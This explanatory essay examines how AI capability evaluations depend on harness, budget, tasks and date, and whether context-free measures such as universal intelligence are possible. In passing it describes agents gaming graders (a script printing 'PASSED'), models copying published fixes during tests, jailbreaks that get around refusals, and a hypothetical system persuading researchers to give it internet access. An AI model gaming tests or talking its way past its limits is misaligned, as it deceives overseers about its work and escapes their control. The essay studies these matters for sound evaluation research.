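# Should AI capability evaluations be tied to a deployment setting or aim at context-free measures?

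## What a capability evaluation holds fixed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, not what it tends to do, which is the subject of propensity evaluations. For example, a model may be able to write a computer virus but refuse nearly everyone who asks for one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms use them to decide whether it could take over particular tasks.

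Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can run the same benchmark on many models and compare the scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the practice from a 1987 speech-to-text test by the US defence research agency DARPA to ImageNet, an image-labelling benchmark whose 2012 results turned the field towards neural networks. People use "benchmark" and "evaluation" loosely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for any set of tasks in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide notes that others call the set a "benchmark" and the testing as a whole an "evaluation". The second usage is handier because a benchmark can stay the same while the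 rest of the testing changes.

### One run, step by step

A hypothetical company has a software-repair agent, which is a language model set up to read, run and change code by itself. The company tests the agent on 100 bugs. The agent fixes 60, so the company reports a score of 60%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 642 repair tasks from open-source projects. Each task comes with a written instruction, a container (a sealed copy of a computer's software, with the project as it stood before the repair), a reference patch that solves the problem, and tests hidden from the agent. Some of these tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others already pass and must continue to do so. A program called the verifier runs the tests and reads the result.

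The evaluator then turns the instruction into a prompt, the text the model receives. There is no standard way to do this, even for a multiple-choice quiz. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that four public code libraries used four different prompts for the same set of science questions. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1.

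A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To repair software it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. The harness shows the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as searching the code for a function name. The harness runs the search inside the container, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and this repeats until the model submits a patch or something stops it. Harnesses differ a good deal. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) contrasts mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code and OpenCode. The first offers one tool, a command line, and stops when the text outgrows what the model can take in. The other two add special tools for searching and editing files, send long sets of standing instructions and compress the history automatically.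 Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it.

Every attempt also has a limit. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task and grade whatever patch exists at the deadline. Other evaluators cap the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Scoring comes last, and the result can depend on where the tests run. Dan and colleagues apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the container and run the hidden tests there. The older set-up graded the patch in the container where the agent had been working, so an agent could get full marks by leaving the code unchanged and replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED".

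The evaluator also has to choose how to count successes. Anthropic explains two common measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Suppose the repair agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task. With three attempts, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%. If it instead always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40, both figures are 60%. With only one attempt per task, both agents would score about 60%, so the evaluator could not tell them apart, though a customer would soon notice the difference.

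### What the 60% depends on besides the model

The best systems now solve more than 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. An agent that scores 60% is therefore either weak or being tested on something harder, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

How much the harness contributes is in dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han object that nearly all such comparisons rest on one run of each combination. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the same run. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent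 by 14 with another. Dan and colleagues also ran three models in three harnesses, and the gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one model and 7.5 for another. A developer's own harness doesn't always help. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the systems that run AI models, two leading models each scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but 73.6% and 69.8% in their developers' harnesses. For a strong recent model, then, changing the harness would probably move the 60% by a few points. Some pairings of model and harness would move it by ten or more, and only a trial run shows which ones.

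The token limit can matter more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task, and its *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on software benchmarks. A tight limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. Extra tokens did not improve scores on a set of health questions, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat result needs careful interpretation, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or the test may have given it no way to use the extra tokens.

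An evaluation also holds fixed the infrastructure it runs on, which can affect the score. Anthropic's engineers varied only the computing resources behind a benchmark of command-line tasks, and *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap between the most and least generous set-ups. Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model can change its score, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors that count as failures.

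Internet access can change what a repair task measures, because the bugs are real and their fixes are usually online. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, two families of models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the hosting site blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. If the company in the example left the network open, its 60% score may partly reflect looking up published fixes. That might be fine for an agent that will have web access at work, but most of the bugs it meets there will have no published fix.

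The 60% score depends partly on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. If the 100 bugs are a random sample from a task family (all the tasks the claim is meant to cover), the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%.

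However, they are seldom a random sample, because people choose the bugs and write them up. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the 500 Python tasks of an earlier and very widely used benchmark and found mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. How the tasks are written matters as much as which ones are chosen. When Dan and colleagues audited the 731 tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired or discarded 480. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something the instruction never mentioned. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but nothing in the instruction indicated that the ending should be dropped from "Sample.app", and no system in the earlier round passed. After the engineers added the missing detail, all five systems they tried solved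 the task. Some of the company's 40 failures could be of this sort, and improving the model would not be the right fix for them.

The last thing an evaluation holds fixed is the date. A container freezes the project, but everything outside it keeps changing. Dan and colleagues found that one harness would not install on some of the older containers because their operating system had reached the end of its support. Terminal-Bench (2026), the benchmark of command-line tasks that Anthropic's engineers used, revised 28 of its tasks in May 2026, and the largest gains came where this kind of drift, unsuitable resource limits or faulty descriptions had caused the failures. Harnesses change even faster, and Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular ones. The older a bug is, the more likely it is that its fix was in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination.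 OpenAI cited contamination and faulty design when it concluded that SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Brand and Denain had examined, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Elicitation

An evaluator controls many of these things, and adjusting them to draw out the best performance a model can give is called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

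Without a record of the elicitation, readers can't tell whether the model is unable to fix the 40 bugs it failed on or whether nobody found the prompt, tool or allowance with which it could. Too much tuning can instead overstate the model's ability. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt on all 100 bugs until the agent passes 60, the result partly measures how well the prompt suits those bugs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and report results only on the rest. It also accepts more modest aims than eliciting the best possible performance, such as finding out how a model does in ordinary use.

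### The score as a function of model and setting

All this fits into a short notation. Write the score as S(M, E), where M is the model and E is the setting: everything outside the model that the result depends on, including harness, tools, budget, tasks, people, institutions and date. For a benchmark of n tasks with one attempt at each,

S(M, E) = (1/n) × [p₁(M, E) + p₂(M, E) + … + pₙ(M, E)],

where pᵢ(M, E) is the chance that the model solves task i in that setting. The company's 60 out of 100 is an estimate of this average from one run. Zhang and colleagues use a narrower version, B(M, H), in which H is the harness alone. The wider E is needed because the authors of the tasks, the token limit and the year can all move the score while the harness stays the same.

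Evaluators have to decide what belongs to M and what belongs to E. Carro and colleagues separate what identifies a system, such as its version and whether it has had extra training, from its operational context, such as tools, configuration and budget. Under this division, retraining a model produces a new M, while improving the prompt only changes E. Elicitation through prompts and tools is then a search for an E that gives a high S(M, E).

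An indexed result is one stated with the setting in which it holds. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls a leaderboard entry of the form "Model M, 65%" uninformative, and asks for the harness version, the task set version and a digital fingerprint of the test environment alongside the model's name. An indexed version of the company's claim might read: model M, in mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, with no web access, 50 minutes and one attempt per bug, fixed 60 of 100 bugs from open-source Python projects in November 2026, according to hidden tests. Even this version omits the token count and whether the projects' maintainers would have accepted the patches.

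An evaluator can report only S(M, E) for a named E, or look for a context-free measure, a quantity that depends on M alone and describes what the model brings to any setting. Giving every model the same harness does not by itself produce a context-free measure. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs all models in mini-SWE-agent, which makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still S(M, E) at one particular E. Zhang and colleagues accept the resulting ranking only for the harness that produced it.

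A context-free measure would be easy to find if the score split into two parts, S(M, E) = a(M) + b(E), one for the model and one for the setting. The gap between two models would then be the same in every setting, and a(M) would be the number to report. Measured scores do not split this way. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points across all the budgets tried. A context-free measure could still take another form, such as a profile of several abilities that predicts scores in many settings.

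People with a particular decision to make are drawn to indexed results because they can compare the test conditions with their own and others can repeat the test. A context-free measure appeals to those who have to judge a model before they know where it will be used, since it would apply to harnesses, users and uses that nobody has tested yet.

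## Saying what the claim is about: the model in general or the model in one setting

"This model can repair software" could be a claim about the model wherever someone uses it, or about the model in one company's product. The two claims need different evidence, and either can be true while the other is false.

The word "can" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to language models. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that "he can" sometimes refers to an ability, sometimes to an opportunity and sometimes to both. A strong swimmer tied to a chair has the ability to swim but no opportunity, so whether he "can" swim depends on why someone is asking.

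### The conditional analysis

Carro and colleagues cite a definition of capability by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), who adapted an old account of human abilities to machine learning. The old account says that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The version for models, called the conditional analysis, says that a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many tasks of type X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

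The background conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the tools. The definition requires only that some suitable set of conditions exists, because poor conditions can hide an ability. An expert on vases doesn't lose the ability to recognise forgeries when the lights are dim, and a model doesn't lose the ability to do arithmetic when the prompt is bad. Success has to be reliable because a program that picks words at random will occasionally answer any question correctly.

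The clause about the best explanation deals with correct answers reached for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The correct reply is no evidence that the model can add. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through rules of thumb such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

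Harding and Sharadin call an output that is directed at X a case of "trying", without supposing that the model wants anything. Under their test, the output should change when something that matters to X changes, and stay the same when something else changes. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to say "57" fails because its answer stays the same when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57 by luck, but it will probably give a different answer when "+" becomes "plus". A model that says 56 for the original sum and 57 for 24 + 34 passes the test, so it counts as trying to add even though both answers are wrong.

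The test may not work for translation, where almost any change to the source text matters and there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops working. If two abilities always produce the same outputs, an evaluator can't tell them apart by testing outputs and would have to study the model's internal workings.

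The full evaluation protocol has four stages:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many tasks with a rule for success.
2. Run the tasks under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. Work out how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the rate is high enough under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

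Discarding outputs such as refusals can change a result greatly. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 100 phishing emails. It refuses 90 times and writes 10 emails, 9 of them convincing. The ordinary score is 9%, but the success rate among attempts is 90%. The evaluator then uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, and the model makes 80 attempts, 72 of them convincing. The success rate among attempts is again 90%. In this example, training the model to refuse has changed how often it tries but not how well it does when it tries. The first run is much weaker evidence, however, because the 95% confidence interval for 10 attempts runs from about 60% to 98%, compared with about 81% to 95% for 80 attempts. The model may also have attempted only the easier requests in the first run.

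Perfect refusal training would be a harder case. If no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a phishing email, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still succeed if it tried. Keith Lehrer raised the same objection to the account of human abilities in 1968. His example was a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he tried but is unable to try. One repair is to require that a suitable action be practically available. For a language model, this would mean having some real probability of producing the necessary text. That probability depends on the prompt, so the repair makes the definition depend on the setting again.

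Other definitions look at average conditions instead of the best ones. *Position* (2025), which calls on evaluators to state their theory of capability, writes a model's score on a question as

score = ability + shift due to the wording + random error.

With this extra term, the scores alone don't determine the ability, because a high score could come from a capable model or a lucky wording. The paper's theories therefore assume that an evaluator can recover the ability only by averaging over the ways people would naturally phrase the question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if mean performance over a stated range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording.

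Suppose a model scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three natural wordings of the same task. If reliability means scoring at least 80%, the model has the capability under the conditional analysis, because one good wording is enough, but its average of 60% falls short. The best score matters more for assessing misuse, since an attacker will keep the wording that works, while the average better predicts what ordinary users will get.

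### A capability in one deployment

The conditional analysis as it stands describes a generic capability, one the model has if suitable conditions exist somewhere. People who deploy a model usually care about a deployment-specific capability, one it has under the conditions and inputs of a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin adapt their protocol to deployment-specific capabilities in three steps.

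The evaluator first chooses tasks that resemble those the model will be given in deployment, in similar proportions, and decides how accurate an answer must be. How closely the tasks match is called the test's ecological validity. Next, the evaluator lists which conditions the deployment fixes and which can vary. On a chatbot's website, the developer fixes the harness and the temperature, and users can change only what they type. Some customer-service systems offer a menu of questions, so even the wording stays the same. Finally, when testing whether the model is trying to do the task, the evaluator makes only changes that could occur in the deployment. If all the customers write in English, the model's response to a question in Finnish is irrelevant.

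This last step means that a model can have a deployment-specific capability without the generic one. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who works for an auctioneer and has memorised which of the vases that pass through the saleroom are forgeries. He couldn't judge an unfamiliar vase, but he never sees one, so the auctioneer can rely on him. A repair agent that downloads published fixes is in the same position if it only works on old bugs whose fixes are online.

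Conversely, a model can have a generic capability without the deployment-specific one. Suppose a model can write harmful instructions, but a filter blocks every such answer before the user sees it, which real filters don't always do. The model and filter together can't give anyone harmful instructions, so they lack the deployment-specific capability. The model itself still has the generic capability, which the filter masks, much as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile. The filter only helps while it is in place, and someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without it.

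### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

A second vocabulary comes from AI auditing. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, starts from a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for acting on the world. Internet access and a large number of users are both affordances.

Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A chatbot saved to disk but not running has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual one. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. In the framework's example, GPT-4 may not be able to add two six-digit numbers on its own,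 but with a web browser it could find an online calculator.

Reachable capabilities matter most for systems that can get themselves more access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is talking to researchers through one terminal. It can do little now, but it may be able to persuade them to connect it to the internet. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the system stays the same.

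The two vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| Question | Conditional analysis | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could it do X in some setting? | Generic capability | Absolute capability |
| Can it do X in its present setting? | Deployment-specific capability | Contextual capability |
| Could it do X after obtaining more tools or access? | No separate term | Reachable capability |

The match isn't exact, because Sharkey and colleagues define capabilities by what a system could do, without requiring it to succeed reliably. They also include standing prompts and retrieval databases (collections of documents that a model can search) in the system, whereas Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights and treat everything else as background conditions. Sharkey and colleagues therefore split the harness, counting its prompts as part of the system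 and the program that passes text around as an affordance.

Suppose a developer adds the manual for a hacking tool to a model's system prompt, and the model can now use the tool. For Sharkey and colleagues, this is a changed system with new absolute capabilities that needs a new audit. Under the conditional analysis, it is the same model in better conditions, and it had the generic capability all along. If the developer announces that the update "adds no new capabilities", that could be true under the conditional analysis but false in Sharkey and colleagues' terms.

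### What testing can settle

Let S\*(M, E) be the model's success rate in setting E, counting only genuine attempts, and let r be the rate that counts as reliable. Then

- M has the generic capability if S\*(M, E) ≥ r for at least one E, and
- M lacks it if S\*(M, E) < r for every E.

One setting in which the model succeeds reliably is therefore enough to establish a generic capability. Where even one occurrence is too many, as with working instructions for a nerve agent, evaluators may set r so low that a single success is enough. But failure in a thousand settings doesn't refute the claim, since the model might succeed in another. Under the protocol, a model lacks a capability if no set of conditions lets it succeed reliably, but evaluators can try only some of those sets.

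Sharkey and colleagues accept this limit on tests of behaviour and hope that studying a model's internal workings will eventually overcome it. For example, if researchers could see that a system contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a bioweapon. They would still have to specify the system's affordances, because a system with a web browser might look the information up.

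Recent AISI tests show that a model can fail a task because its token budget was too small. One of AISI's simulated computer networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In a set of narrower hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million, the limit AISI had used in earlier work, would have recorded these as tasks the models couldn't do. AISI now treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test ends.

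A deployment-specific claim is easier to test because the setting E is fixed. If the repair agent fixes 60 of 100 randomly chosen bugs, that is evidence against the claim that it fixes 80% of bugs in that setting and evidence for the claim that it fixes at least half. The result doesn't support a claim about a setting with other tools or harder bugs unless someone can show that the differences don't matter. Reliable success in one deployment shows that a suitable setting exists, provided that the model is doing X and not, say, reciting memorised answers. But a generic capability doesn't guarantee success in any given deployment, as the filter example shows.

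An evaluator can also make a bounded claim, between these two, that the model doesn't reliably do X in any setting within a stated range. The range might cover all public harnesses, with up to 50 million tokens per task and no further training. There are still too many possible prompts to try them all, but the evaluator can search the range systematically, and anyone who finds a success inside it has refuted the claim. The evaluator can sensibly base the range on a likely attacker's resources. AISI uses its elicitation experiments partly for this purpose, because malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

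### If any tool may be added

Unless the allowed settings are limited, a model too easily counts as having a generic capability. A weak model with a tool that forwards every question to a much stronger one will "reliably succeed" at almost everything the stronger model can do. Similarly, the repair agent would score 100% if it had a tool that returned the reference patch for each bug.

Harding and Sharadin saw part of this problem. Their requirement that the model be trying excludes a prompt that already contains the answer, since the model is then only repeating what it has read, but it doesn't exclude a good tool. If a model sends 23 + 34 to a calculator, its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the test for trying. Sharkey and colleagues' framework has the same gap, because it treats six-digit addition through a web calculator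 as a reachable capability, and every reachable capability is also an absolute one. Any system that can use a browser would then have the absolute capability to do anything that some website can do for it.

This may be the right answer for someone worried about harm, because the harm is the same whether the model or a website did the arithmetic. But such a measure doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one with good tools. Evaluators can check for this by testing a much weaker model in the same setting. If the score barely falls, most of it comes from the tools.

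It is also possible to measure separately what a model does with help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, breaks a task into steps and tests each step in three ways. Natural capability is the model's success rate when it gets no help with the earlier steps, intrinsic capability is the rate when the evaluator supplies correct results for them, and resilience capability is the rate when the evaluator supplies wrong ones. In symbols,

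Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

where X = 1 means success on the step and do(A = a) means that the evaluator sets the help A to a, which can be correct, absent or wrong. Suppose a model has to read two values off a chart and subtract one from the other. If it succeeds 50% of the time alone and 95% of the time when someone gives it the values, its main weakness is in reading charts. The score of 95% then comes with a statement of what the setting provided. But the evaluator has to decide what the steps are, and any help that nobody has listed goes unmeasured.

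### Where the model ends

To limit the settings, an evaluator needs a rule for where M ends and E begins. Harding and Sharadin think this is largely a matter of convention and suggest looking at what evaluators hold fixed. The more consistently evaluators hold a feature fixed across evaluations of a model, the more sense it makes to treat that feature as part of the model.

This rule fits much of ordinary practice. People rarely say what a model can do on a particular make of chip, so they have little reason to treat the chip as a separate condition. The rule also explains why Harding and Sharadin leave out the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers train a model with one tokenizer, but researchers have improved performance on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text is split.

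As a general rule, however, it is awkward because the boundary moves when evaluators change their habits, even if the model stays the same. The boundary can also differ between groups of evaluators. Outsiders who reach a model only through the developer's website can't remove its filter. The filter stays fixed in all their tests, so by this rule it is part of the model and can't be masking a capability of the model. The developer's staff, who can switch the filter off, would reach the opposite conclusion about the same product.

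It makes more sense to ask who could change each part of the setup and whether the claim must still hold after they do. For a bank's help desk, the model, harness and filter can count as one system as long as the bank controls all three. For a claim about what happens if someone steals the weights, everything except the weights belongs to the setting, and the thief may change even the weights by training the model further. The rule about fixed features also doesn't determine which tools a setting may contain, so the evaluator has to list those separately.

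As with software repair, whether the harness counts as part of the model or part of the setting can matter a lot or very little. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst harnesses were 28 percentage points apart on the harder tasks when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures. The simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

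METR (2026), from a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, got a different result when it compared METR's general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of resamplings of the data for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. For those two models, it would have mattered little whether the harness counted as part of the model or part of the setting.

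### Spurious and real bottlenecks

An evaluator still has to decide which failures to attribute to the setting. In March 2024, METR proposed sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them, so that evaluators could estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement without having to make all of those improvements themselves.

A spurious bottleneck is a failure with an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. METR advised evaluators to correct for these even during the final test, by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the failure and continuing, or counting the run as a success. A real bottleneck has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR advised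 evaluators to try to overcome such failures on a separate set of practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. It classed a third group of failures as "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may do harm on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators could either patch these failures in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept the ones that remained.

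The scheme puts a practical limit on "some suitable setting exists." It allows general repairs but not a special fix for each task, so it rules out a tool that returns the reference patch. It would still allow a calculator, which is reasonable because most real users have one.

The weak point of METR's recommendations is that what counts as an obvious fix depends on what engineers know at the time. In 2024, METR listed as a real bottleneck the difficulty of fitting everything an agent needs to remember on a long task into its context window. Claude Code and OpenCode now compress the agent's history automatically. Compression can still lose something important, but an evaluator who used a harness without it today would be leaving out a standard tool. METR also listed poor harnesses and tools as a possible cause of "real" failures, so a "real" failure was not necessarily the model's fault.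 Counting a refusal as a success is risky too, because it assumes the model would have done the task correctly. METR described its recommendations as "informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

Evaluators still correct spurious failures. In its 2026 comparison, METR found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. It also looked for cheating. Giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary result. More significantly, evaluators now measure how performance rises with the token budget. AISI tests leading models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working on a way to tell when a budget is large enough to be informative. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens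 increased the length of hacking tasks it could complete with an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

This makes it harder to say what "the best the model can do" means. METR's (2026) review of ability metrics includes the score at a fixed level of spending and the score at the point where further spending stops helping much. If performance never levels off, the second score is not well defined. An evaluator can instead report how much it costs to reach a given score, which is easier to compare with what a user or an attacker could afford.

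The company with the repair agent therefore has to decide what it wants to claim before it designs a test. To claim that its product fixes about 60% of the bugs customers send, it needs to test a sample of those bugs with the product's own harness and the budget that customers normally pay for. To claim that nobody could use the underlying model to break into a computer network, it would have to search across the prompts, harnesses and budgets available to an attacker, and publish the limits of that search with the result.

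## Trying to define a measure over all environments

An evaluator can search only a limited range of an attacker's prompts, harnesses and budgets, so the resulting claim covers only that range. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure without this limit. It defined an agent's intelligence as the sum of its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. No other measure has a better claim to be context-free, so it is a good example for examining what such a measure has to assume.

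### The formula

Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain the game to the agent.

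An environment in this sense is narrower than a deployment setting. It includes the task and the scoring but not a language model's harness, which is part of the agent because it helps determine the next action.

The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
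- μ is one environment: a computable rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, a universal computer that the evaluator chooses in advance. In practice, this amounts to choosing a programming language.
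- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple ones more weight.

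The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward in chess and very little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to write down. A crude learning program that records which action has led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it would get some reward in many simple environments.

Nobody can compute Υ, however. Finding K(μ) would require checking that no program shorter than the one already found describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The length of any program that describes the environment is an upper limit on K(μ), but there is no general way to prove that the program is the shortest. Legg and Hutter didn't see this as a reason to drop the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence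 as one with no significant regularity, although a real test can detect only some regularities. In the same way, Υ could be an ideal that practical tests approximate.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem for a context-free measure. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, whose shortest programs are 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/8. On another machine with a built-in command for something that B needs, the lengths might be reversed.

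| | Score in A | Score in B | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

Agent 1 wins on the first machine and agent 2 on the second, although neither agent has changed. Agent 1 scores 0.5 higher than agent 2 in A and 0.8 lower in B, so it wins only if A has more than 1.6 times the weight of B.

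Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way. In partial defence, they pointed out that any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length. If the translators in both directions are at most c bits long, switching machines changes each environment's complexity by at most c bits and its weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This limit is weak, because one bit is enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.

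Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that when the measure covers all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads them to that point, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's action and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse. Any ranking of the two agents therefore depends on the weights given to these environments.

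Leike and Hutter then showed how far the choice of machine can move a score. They used a version of the measure that discounts later rewards and covers a slightly wider class of environments. Their main test case was AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for. They constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

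The choice of machine can also bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while an agent copies the favoured behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

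### Natural machines and practical approximations

This conclusion rests on machines built to produce a particular answer, and Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. An evaluator using an ordinary programming language wouldn't get such extreme results by accident. But defending the measure on these grounds requires a rule for deciding which machines are natural, and the attempts to find one have failed.

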